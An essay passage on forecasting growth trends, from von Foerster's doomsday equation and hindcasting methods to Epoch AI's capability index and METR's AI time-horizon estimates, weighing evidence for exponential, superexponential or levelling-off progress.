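For about thirty years, the population was slightly larger than the formula predicted. Umpleby pointed this out in *Science* in 1987, and Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that it was still true in 1994, about halfway to the singularity. After that, the prediction rose above the actual population, and by 2011 it was 70% too high.

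Checking the growth rate would have revealed the formula's failure about ten years earlier than checking only the population size. The formula gives a growth rate of 0.99/(2026.87 − t), which is 1.6% a year in 1964, 2.4% in 1985 and about 6% in 2010. According to Hüsler and Sornette, the actual rate peaked at about 2% in 1964 and was about 1% by 2010. In the 1980s it was 1.8%, already well below the formula's rate, while the population was still above the curve.

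### Why a long, close fit wasn't enough

Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that they had to extrapolate only 4% beyond their last data point. That is true in years, but most of a hyperbola's growth comes near the end. Under their formula, population grew about 28-fold between year 0 and 1958 and would grow another 66-fold between 1958 and the last year before the singularity, so they were extrapolating over more doublings than their data covered.

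Population growth may not have been hyperbolic for much of the two thousand years. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the history with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that growth began as a slow exponential, sped up gradually and became hyperbolic only around 1700. The fitted singularity date also depends on the formula's other constants. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the formula, shows that a singularity around 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 also fits reasonably well.

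The margin of five and a half years assumes that the formula is right and only its constants are uncertain, so it can't account for people deciding to have fewer children. The 1960 paper also includes a calculation that, with the evidence of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the 2026 date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These figures show that the fitted date became steadier as data accumulated. They don't test the formula on past data, because they compare the earlier forecasts with the 2026 forecast and not with anything that had happened.

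Von Foerster might have accepted much of this. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with him, calls it tongue-in-cheek in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026). The last page of von Foerster's paper proposes a "peoplo-stat" that would keep the average family at just over two children. Hüsler and Sornette defend the formula on similar grounds, arguing that the singularity is a sign that the system will change its behaviour, and that the demographers who attacked the formula wrongly took the singularity literally. The behaviour did change, but the growth rate peaked 62 years before the singular date, so the date was a poor guide to when the change would happen.

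### Forecasting from a pretended past

Researchers can test how well a curve forecasts without waiting decades. They fit it only to data from before some past date, forecast the years that followed and compare the forecasts with what happened. This is called hindcasting or backtesting.

1. Choose a past date and hide every later reading.
2. Fit the curve to the remaining readings.
3. Extend the curve and record how far it misses each hidden reading, along with the horizon, which is how far ahead that reading lies.
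4. Move the date forward by one reading and repeat.
5. Average the errors at each horizon and compare the curves.

Some researchers fit each curve to only the latest few readings, so the window of data moves along with the date. Others use expanding-window cross-validation, which keeps all the readings from the start, so the window grows.

The six readings in the previous section's example were 0, 1.0, 2.2, 3.6, 5.2 and 7.0 doublings. A straight line fitted to all six never misses by more than 0.33 doublings, but lines fitted to only the earlier readings forecast the later ones much less accurately. A line fitted to the first four forecasts 4.7 for year 4 and 5.9 for year 5, which are too low by 0.5 and 1.1. A line fitted to the first five forecasts 6.3 for year 5, which is too low by 0.7. These forecast errors are 3.5 to 11 times each line's largest error on the readings used to fit it.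 A quadratic would forecast the later readings exactly, because all six lie on one.

Errors in the readings affect flexible curves most. When someone fits a quadratic to four yearly readings and extends it two years, the random error in the forecast is 5.7 times the error in a single reading. For a straight line it is 1.6 times. In this example, the two curves forecast year 5 equally well if each reading is typically off by about 15%. If the readings are noisier than that, the straight line forecasts better on average, even though the true curve is the quadratic. An out-of-sample test therefore favours the curve that forecasts best from the available data, which may be simpler than the true one.

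### A benchmark from 53 technologies

A complicated curve should at least forecast better than a simple one. The usual benchmark is a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested this model on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and Japanese beer.

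With an ordinary trend line, a cost that is unusually low this year should be back near the line next year. In a random walk, a shock like this is permanent and progress continues from the new level, so the forecast starts from the latest reading and adds the average yearly change. Nagy and his co-authors had used trend lines on similar data, and Farmer and Lafond found that the trend lines gave less accurate short-term forecasts on average than a random walk did.

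Farmer and Lafond estimated the drift from only five yearly changes at a time, which let them make 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. They also derived how large the errors should be. If m is the number of past yearly changes and τ is the number of years ahead, the average squared error is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m),

measured in units of the technology's estimated yearly variation, squared. The τ in the brackets comes from new shocks, which add up over time. The τ²/m comes from error in the estimated drift, which the forecast repeats every year, and it becomes the larger of the two once τ exceeds m. The table gives the square root, which is the typical error.

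| Years ahead | Typical error, 5 past changes | Typical error, 16 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 |

The forecast errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies, but the average squared error was about twice as large as predicted, because good years tend to follow good years and so shocks build on one another. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the model matched the errors at every horizon up to 20 years.

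A forecast that accounts for its uncertainty can have a wide range, as with solar panel prices. These fell by about 10% a year over 33 years, to $0.82 per watt in 2013. At that rate, the price would be about $0.15 in 2030, but the model's 95% range runs from about $0.02 to more than $1, with a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors shrank as they used more years of data, up to 16, which is expected if each technology improves at a constant rate. If progress had been superexponential, constant-rate forecasts would have been too pessimistic. The forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead, and beyond that actual progress was slightly slower than forecast.

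Farmer and Lafond's test of forecasts for 53 technologies is evidence for exponential progress over a decade or two, but not over a century. Most of the technologies are chemicals with short records, and Farmer and Lafond note that long histories of computing show superexponential improvement. They also removed 13 other technologies that had shown no clear improvement over their whole record. A forecaster in the past couldn't have known which ones to remove, so the test probably makes the forecasts look a little more accurate than they would have been.

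The six thousand forecasts in Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts of 53 technologies are not independent tests, because neighbouring forecasts share most of their data and one unexpected change causes large errors in many of them. To account for this, Farmer and Lafond simulated technologies that followed their model, ran the same hindcasts on them and checked whether the real errors fell within the simulated range.

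A hindcast can also use information that was not available at the forecast date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) forecasts costs from the total quantity produced, and its hindcasts use the actual figures for later production. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but a real forecaster would have to predict production as well.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

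In April 2026 Epoch AI ran an expanding-window test on AI capabilities, using its own index, ECI, as one of the measures. A single benchmark can't show a long trend because benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. The best models then all score near the maximum, so their scores no longer show which is more capable.

Epoch AI gets round this with item response theory, a method that education researchers developed to compare students who sat different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, each AI model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

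1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how sharply scores differ between models of similar capability. WeirdML, which asks models to write machine-learning code for unusual datasets, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

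Epoch AI estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the benchmark results. It then sets the scale so that Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. A model gets a score only if at least four of its benchmark results are between 10% and 90%.

The formula makes ECI a log scale for the odds of success, meaning the expected score divided by its shortfall from 100%. These odds equal e^(α(C − D)), so they double with every 3.3 points of capability on ARC-AGI and every 8.7 points on WeirdML. If a model series gains the same number of points every year, its odds grow exponentially, and if its yearly gains increase, its odds grow superexponentially.

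This depends on the logistic formula, because another curve that rises from 0 to 1 would stretch the scale differently and might create or remove a bend. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, only differences between scores have meaning. Ho and colleagues nevertheless thought that the underlying method could detect a rapid acceleration, such as AI systems might cause by automating AI research.

### Eight curves and four measures

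Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves on four measures. The measures are ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two indexes that Epoch AI built in much the same way as ECI, one from several mathematics benchmarks and the other from WeirdML alone. METR estimates the time horizon from the success of AI systems on tasks that human experts have timed.

Epoch AI prepared the data for each measure in four ways, to check whether the result depended on the choice.

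- The record series is the version that Epoch AI and METR had used by default in earlier analyses.
- The named series keeps the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants.
- The daily maximum gives the best score available on each day, so it stays flat between records.
- The daily interpolation draws a straight line from each record to the next.

The last version deals with a problem in record series. When companies release models more often, records arrive in smaller, more frequent steps, which can look like faster progress.

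The table lists the curves, where y is the measure and t is time in years. The last column applies when y is a logarithm, as it is for the time horizon.

| Curve | Formula for y | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | constant |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, another for the rest | constant within each group |
| Piecewise line | a + bt, with at most one change of slope | constant, with at most one change |
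| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | shrinks, ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | shrinks roughly as 1/t |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | shrinks as a power of t |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | halves over equal intervals |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | reaches zero at t₀ |

The curves are named for their shape in y, the logarithm of the time horizon. An exponential in y means the time horizon itself grows doubly exponentially. A hyperbola in y is steeper than ordinary hyperbolic growth, whose logarithm is a constant minus ln(t_s − t). None of the eight curves has that form, so the study didn't directly test ordinary hyperbolic growth in the time horizon.

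Epoch AI fitted all eight curves to a first training window, forecast the later data, then added one observation to the window and repeated the process. The first window ended in January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML, which gave each curve at least four or five points. Epoch AI measured the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared miss, for the next point and for all points within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It had chosen the six-month error as its main measure in advance, which guarded against picking a horizon because it favoured a particular curve.

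Epoch AI then tested how robust the ranking was by leaving out one observation at a time, or a block of 10% of the days in the daily series, and comparing the curves again. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these repeats joined the set of best-performing curves. In a series of 20 records, beating it once is enough. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal significance test.

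On ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the study found strong evidence that progress had been faster than a single straight line fitted to data from 2023 onwards. The split between reasoning models and other models did best across the three. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, started higher and improved two to three times as fast, which agrees with the gains on ECI of 14 points a year with reasoning training and 6 without it. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best.

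### One change of speed or a continuing one

On the three measures that sped up, several other curves that bend upwards also forecast well, and Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate. Some of those curves imply very different futures. After a one-time change of slope, the doubling time falls only once, but it keeps falling if y follows a quadratic, an exponential or a hyperbola.

A six-month test can't easily separate these possibilities. Suppose ECI is now rising by 14 points a year, and either stays at that rate or speeds up, with the rate increasing by 4 points a year every year. The last column assumes that 5 points of ECI correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, as they roughly did when Epoch AI launched the index.

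| Time ahead | Gain at a constant rate | Gain at a rising rate | Ratio of time horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7 points | 7.5 points | 1.07 |
| 1 year | 14 points | 16 points | 1.3 |
| 2 years | 28 points | 36 points | 3 |
| 4 years | 56 points | 88 points | 84 |

After six months the two cases differ by half a point, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart. Errors in the scores could easily hide a gap that small. But after four years the time horizons in the two cases would differ 84-fold.

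The cause of the acceleration therefore matters as much as the fit. If it came from a new way of training models, the faster rate could last as long as the method keeps producing gains, but a second speed-up would be unlikely unless developers found another method. If it came from AI systems speeding up AI research, the rate should keep rising. The timing suggests the first cause, but several changes arrived within a few months. Models began to reason at length, developers relied more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and users used more computing power for each answer. Epoch AI's label "reasoning" covers all of these changes.

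The reasoning split also had the benefit of hindsight. The first reasoning models came out in September 2024, after the first training windows for ECI and the time horizon had closed, so nobody forecasting in June 2024 would have thought to draw a separate line for them. The piecewise line is a fairer comparison because its change of slope has to be estimated from the training data, using an information criterion (BIC). A good score for the split means that it forecast well once the change had happened, not that anyone could have used it to foresee the change.

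The scores may also have included some later information. Epoch AI calculates every ECI value from all available results, so a 2023 model's score can shift when newer models are tested on the same benchmarks. The study excluded later models when fitting the curves but used scores from a single version of the index. The effect is probably small, though a strict hindcast would recalculate the index at every step.

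The three positive results overlap because they cover many of the same models and because the mathematics index includes FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME, which also count towards ECI. All three measures also concentrate on programming and mathematics. The companies have worked hard on these fields, which are easy to train on with reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

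Progress on WeirdML may not have sped up, even though the benchmark involves programming. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such restricted conditions. But the data include only about a year of models from before reasoning training, so the test had little power to detect a change of slope.

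## Telling continued growth from the start of an S-curve

The eight curves in Epoch AI's test differ in whether they show progress speeding up, but none has a ceiling. Many people who doubt AI forecasts expect progress to level off. They are right that the growth must end, since no real quantity can grow exponentially forever, but it is much harder to tell from the data whether the end is near.

### How small the early gap is

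The logistic curve is S = K/(1 + Be^(−kt)), where K is the ceiling. Early on, the 1 in the denominator is tiny beside Be^(−kt), and dropping it leaves the exponential E = (K/B)e^(kt). Since Be^(−kt) equals K/E, the full formula becomes S = EK/(E + K). The logistic curve's shortfall, as a share of the exponential, is then

(E − S)/E = E/(E + K) = S/K.

A logistic curve falls below the exponential it initially follows by a percentage equal to the share of its ceiling already reached. At 1% of the ceiling, it is 1% below the exponential, and the quantity still has a hundredfold increase ahead of it. If readings are typically off by 30%, a single reading won't clearly differ from the exponential until the quantity reaches about a quarter of its ceiling, when only two doublings are left.

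Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the analyst knows the exponential. In practice the analyst fits it to the same readings, so the fitted line tilts to follow the bend. With eight readings, one per initial doubling time, and the last at a quarter of the ceiling, the best-fitting exponential is off by at most 9% at any reading. If the last reading is at half the ceiling, the largest miss is only 17%. With errors of 30%, a significance test on those eight readings would detect the bend about one time in five at best.

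### Why early estimates of the ceiling are unstable

Rearranging the formula gives the ceiling as K = S/(1 − S/E). The denominator is the relative gap between the curves, which is small early on, so a slight error in the reading causes a large error in the estimated ceiling. The table shows the estimated ceiling as a multiple of the true one when the exponential is known exactly and the reading is 10% too low or too high.

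| Share of the ceiling reached | Reading 10% too low | Reading 10% too high |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.31 | no ceiling |
| 10% | 0.47 | 11 |
| 25% | 0.69 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 1.2 |

At 5%, the high reading lies above the exponential, so no ceiling fits it. The estimate of the ceiling becomes stable near the inflection point, where yearly gains begin to shrink. On a logistic curve, this point is at half the ceiling.

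Forecasts from METR's time-horizon data depend heavily on which curve is fitted. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits an exponential curve, two superexponential curves and one that saturates. Their scores for predicting left-out results differ by at most about 6 points, too little to choose between them, and adding METR's older results left the scores equally close. The exponential reaches a time horizon of one month around September 2028, and one of the superexponential curves reaches it around November 2027. The saturating curve almost never reaches it.

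### A sigmoid fitted to METR's data

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) makes the most developed case for saturation. It argues that developers first improved language models by scaling up data and model size, until this became too expensive. Training models to reason then produced a second wave of progress, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. New techniques usually improve fastest just after they are introduced, so we would expect rapid gains since then even if reasoning levels off soon. Anyone who extends the exponential therefore assumes that someone will find another technique as productive as reasoning before progress from reasoning slows.

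Ge and colleagues first fitted a single logistic curve, or sigmoid, to METR's time horizons for 15 models that were the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, whereas METR had placed it far in the future.

They then split each model's time horizon into two parts:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning),

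where γ₁ and γ₂ are constants, base and reasoning each follow a logistic curve, and the reasoning term is zero for models that don't reason. The inflection point came out at 21 November 2024 for base capabilities and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

To compare the curves, they calculated the mean squared error. The last column takes its square root, in minutes.

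| Curve | What the fit optimised | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | error in the horizon | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two-part model, sigmoid parts | likelihood of task results | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | error in the log of the horizon | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two-part model, flexible curves (splines) | likelihood of task results | 512 | 23 minutes |
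| Two-part model, exponential parts | likelihood of task results | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The single sigmoid's score is 12 times better than the exponential's, but the comparison favours the sigmoid because it was the only curve fitted to minimise the error that the table measures. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. Measuring errors in minutes also gives the newest models nearly all the weight. A 20% error is 27 minutes on GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but only one minute on a five-minute horizon, so after squaring, the first counts about 750 times as much. The score therefore depends very little on how well a curve matches the first several years of growth.

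The last row shows how much the fitting method matters. With γ₂ at zero, the two-part model with exponential parts is a single exponential like METR's, so its best fit can't be worse than METR's curve. Its error is more than eight times larger because the researchers fitted it to something else. The table therefore can't show which shape is right.

### A product of S-curves

Ge and colleagues also proved a theorem about progress that depends on several components, each of which levels off. They multiplied k logistic curves with inflection points at times α, 2α and so on up to kα, with α at least 2. Up to time 0, the product grows roughly as e^(kx), where x is time. Between the first and last inflection points it is roughly

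e^(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²),

which rises more and more slowly. After the last inflection point it stays between a quarter of the ceiling and the ceiling itself.

A product of k components grows at the sum of their growth rates. Each component's rate falls from 1 to 0 as it passes its inflection point, so the product's growth rate is roughly the number of components that haven't yet levelled off, and it falls in steps from k to 0.

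The theorem makes an eventual plateau plausible if no new components arrive, but it also implies that growth slows before then. With two components, the doubling time would double once the first levelled off. METR's time horizon instead doubled faster after reasoning models arrived. The two-part model can reproduce this because of the 1 in its formula, which stops reasoning from contributing any growth before it exists. The theorem leaves out the 1, so it doesn't describe the model the researchers fitted.

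Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible and say they want to show how fragile the forecasts are. The later conference version, *Position*, replaces the question in the title with a flat denial but keeps that modest aim.

### METR's answer, and what it measured next

On its time-horizon page, METR gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic curve. It has seen no sign of growth slowing, and with data from only the left side of the curve, small differences can produce "wildly different asymptotes" (ceilings).

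Both points are sound, but the second also limits what METR can conclude. Suppose the time horizon were following a logistic curve and had reached 10% of its ceiling. Its doubling time would have lengthened only from 7 months to 7.8, a change too small to detect with so few models. The lack of a visible slowdown therefore rules out a ceiling just above the current level, but not one ten times higher. A shrinking doubling time is stronger evidence, because no single logistic curve can produce one.

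The single sigmoid also implies a ceiling on time horizons, which later measurements could test. Its inflection point lies between the releases of OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, which have time horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes and 1 hour 50 minutes according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the implied ceiling is roughly 3 to 3.7 hours.

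Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 set the first new record after the researchers' data ended, with a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, according to *How to game the METR plot*. METR published this result on 19 December 2025, a month after the last model in the researchers' data and seven weeks before the date on the sigmoid paper. The result alone doesn't refute the sigmoid, because the 95% range for the time horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

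Claude Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months after Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for it, with a range of 5.3 to 66, so even the low end was above the implied ceiling. The measurements aren't perfectly comparable, because METR changed its set of tasks in January. But METR (2026) found the same long-run doubling time, 196 days, after switching to the new results for recent models, and for the sigmoid to hold, the change in tasks would have to account for a threefold difference.

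The two-part model was harder to test at first because it agreed with METR's exponential until July 2026. Cotra, of METR, calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information, by November the best models could complete tasks of about a working week. The time horizon had therefore risen above the old exponential instead of levelling off below it, as in the two-part model.

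Forecasters have often predicted too early that a trend would level off. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* compares the sigmoid paper with official forecasts of solar power, which for years showed new installations levelling off almost at once, even as they kept growing. United Nations forecasters also repeatedly and wrongly predicted that the fall in birth rates was about to level off.

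### One S-curve after another

A quantity can also keep growing after the technology behind it has levelled off, if another technology takes over. Suppose each new technology has a ceiling ten times higher than the last and reaches its inflection point ten years later. The total then grows tenfold every decade, although each technology follows an S-curve. If each technology initially grows at 50% a year, compounded continuously, the total alternates between 2.7-fold and 3.7-fold growth over successive five-year periods. On a log chart, the total looks like a straight line with slight waves.

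The line stays straight only if the next technology arrives on time. If it never arrives, the total is only 3% lower five years before the current technology's inflection point, about 10% lower at that point, and 44% lower five years later. A missing successor therefore has little effect on the total until the current technology is already slowing down.

Computing is the standard example of growth that continues because new technologies replace old ones. Kurzweil's chart of computing power per dollar spans five technologies: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Similar changes have happened among integrated circuits. As general-purpose processors stopped getting much faster, graphics processors took the lead on price and performance, and specialised AI chips have since challenged them. Sometimes no new technology takes over. Air speed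 records rose through propellers, turbojets and ramjets, but ramjets topped out at about 3,500 km/h, and Astral Codex Ten notes that nobody had enough economic reason to develop anything faster.

In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025), Jin, Ni and colleagues counted the notable AI systems built since 1950 and fitted the running total with a sum of three logistic curves, one for each historical wave of AI research.

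| Wave | Inflection point | Ceiling (number of systems) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1957 | 15 |
| Second | 1993 | 63 |
| Third | 2024 | 1,665 |

The sum of logistic curves fitted far better than a single logistic curve or an exponential, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. Its AIC, for which lower is better, was 169, compared with 371 for the single logistic curve and 444 for the exponential. Jin and colleagues concluded that the current wave was growing fastest around 2024 and would fade between 2035 and 2040 unless a fundamental breakthrough started another.

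That forecast uses data ending in 2023, before the third wave's inflection point, so small errors could change its estimated ceiling a lot. Jin and colleagues also fitted systems from universities, companies and collaborations between the two separately, and found that the latest wave's inflection point was in 2018 for universities, 2023 for companies and 2022 for collaborations. A total made up mostly of these groups shouldn't have a later inflection point than all three, as the forecast does.

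The number of notable systems also doesn't measure capability, since it can level off or rise regardless of how much each new system improves on the last. The third ceiling is 26 times higher than the second, so the same fit made at the end of the second wave would have missed almost everything that followed.

Both sides can accept that AI progress is a chain of S-curves. They disagree about whether the next one will arrive in time to keep progress going, and fitting a curve to past data can't settle that. Astral Codex Ten suggests that people who know nothing about a trend's cause should expect it to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. If the current era of AI began in 2019 and has lasted seven years, this rule gives a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years. But the estimate depends on the start date. If the relevant trend is training models to reason, which began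 about two years ago, the chance is about 50%.

### Evidence of a ceiling from outside the curve

The best evidence that growth will level off is a known physical or logical limit, because it doesn't have to be estimated from the curve. An epidemic can't infect more people than there are, and a share of a total can't exceed 100%. Jin and colleagues fitted logistic curves to two inputs to AI, the number of internet users (a stand-in for training data) and the number of transistors on graphics processors. Both fits flatten after 2035. The world's population independently limits the number of users, but the ceiling on transistors is inferred from the curve.

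METR's time horizon has no such limit, so any ceiling on it would have to come from what developers put into their models. A rising cost per doubling would be one warning sign. On a logistic curve driven by steady spending, the doubling time at the halfway point is twice what it was at the start, and so is the cost per doubling. If companies spend more to keep up the pace, the curve stays straight on a log scale and the ceiling shows up only in the rising cost.

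A rough calculation for AI shows no such rise. The cost of training a frontier model has grown 3.5-fold a year. If the time horizon doubles every 7 months, as METR first estimated, training cost rises about 2.1-fold per doubling. At the more recent pace of 4.3 months, it rises about 1.6-fold. This leaves out spending on research staff and experiments, which has also grown.

Growth in inputs can also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the recent pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on compute. While that share is small, a company can increase its spending on reinforcement learning much faster than its total budget. Suppose reinforcement learning uses 5% of training compute and grows tenfold a year while the total grows fivefold. Its share doubles every year and reaches 80% after four years, after which it can grow hardly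 any faster than the total. Such a slowdown would not create a ceiling.

Researchers can also look for bottlenecks inside the companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest anyone outside has come to doing this. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. This is direct evidence against a nearby ceiling, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

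Progress can also appear to level off because a test has reached its limit. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the organisation's expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When a model solves almost every task, its estimated horizon depends on a handful of the longest ones. If some of those are faulty or unfair, later models will seem to stop improving, however capable they are.

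Errors in the human completion times can have a similar effect. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that differences between individual people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that affects all tasks equally moves the whole curve up or down without bending it. The curve could bend if stronger human experts attempted the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test. They would finish sooner than typical experts, so the longest tasks would seem shorter than they are. The newest models' horizons would then come out too low, and growth would appear to slow when it hadn't.

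Conversely, a benchmark can rise while performance in real work lags behind. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their staff use AI. For tasks that the models complete 80% of the time, the forecast horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. A constant gap of that size would not be evidence of a ceiling, since the models could find real work harder and still improve at it at the same rate. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

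That would be an early sign of saturation if it continued, but four months is a short time. Over four months, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows 2.2-fold, and one that doubles every 7 months grows 1.5-fold. This difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in a single estimate, such as the one for Claude Opus 4.5.

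## AI time horizons and the evidence for acceleration

METR first estimated that AI time horizons double every 7 months, and its latest estimate is 3.6 months. People who think AI progress is superexponential often point to this drop. How strongly the drop supports their view depends on how METR calculates a doubling time from test results.

### From human task times to a trend

METR starts by timing people on the tasks in its Time Horizon 1.1 test, introduced in January 2026. The test has 228 tasks, mainly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a person anywhere from a few seconds to up to 30 hours. Skilled contractors, with about five years' experience on average, do the tasks as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so one very slow attempt has less influence than it would in an ordinary average. *On the estimation and validity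 of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks have no usable time, and for these METR relies on an expert's estimate.

Each AI model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

success rate = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

A model's 50% time horizon, h, is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. A second parameter, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter than h. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, which is close to METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6, the model succeeds on 82% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is only about 1.2 hours.

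Finally, METR plots the logarithm of h against the release date for the leading models and draws a straight line through the points. The slope gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR doesn't use release dates to estimate h, so the method doesn't build in exponential growth.

A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of two-hour tasks on average, but its success rate varies from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed every attempt at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Overall, how long a task takes people is still a good guide to whether a model will succeed. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the models of the time almost always succeeded on tasks that take people less than four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks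 that take more than about four hours.

METR bases its task lengths on contractors who know nothing about a project in advance, so it compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code would need less time. The tasks also have clear goals that a computer can check. AI systems did worse on messier tasks and when people judged the quality of the whole result.

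### From seven months to 3.6

METR originally estimated that AI time horizons doubled every 7 months, based on models released from 2019 to March 2025. It noted then that growth might have sped up in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months, but only six models supported that. With the larger set of tasks in January 2026, the estimated doubling time for models from 2024 onwards was about 4 months. Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks in November 2026 and put it at 3.6 months.

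| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time to go from one hour to a working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold | 52 months |
| January 2026 | about 4 months | 8-fold | 30 months |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold | 27 months |

Most of the apparent steady drop in doubling time comes from the choice of period. The first estimate averages over six years, and the second begins in 2024. Over the whole history, as noted earlier, the doubling time is still 196 days, or about six and a half months. Two exponentials joined in 2024 would produce the first two rows just as well as a gradual acceleration would. Epoch AI's April 2026 study also favours a single change of speed, since it forecast best with one trend for reasoning models and another for the rest.

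The last drop in doubling time, from 4 months to 3.6, is only 10%, and METR changed the tasks at the same time, so it is hard to call that a second acceleration.

The trend may not apply to some of the newest tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which has driven the gains in programming and mathematics, is harder to use when success is vaguely defined or slow to appear, as with choosing a research direction.

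In 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted the time horizons of models released from early 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. That rules out strong hyperbolic growth over those six years, but the data end before most of the faster models came out.

When both curves are fitted in the same way to horizons up to GPT-5, in August 2025, the exponential fits better, with an error of 0.107 against 0.141 for one of the hyperbolas. In an earlier comparison, a hyperbola had about a third of the exponential's squared error. That comparison was invalid because the exponential had been fitted to the logarithms of the horizons, while the hyperbola had been fitted to the horizons themselves and the errors were measured on the horizons themselves. The sigmoid fit described earlier has a similar problem.

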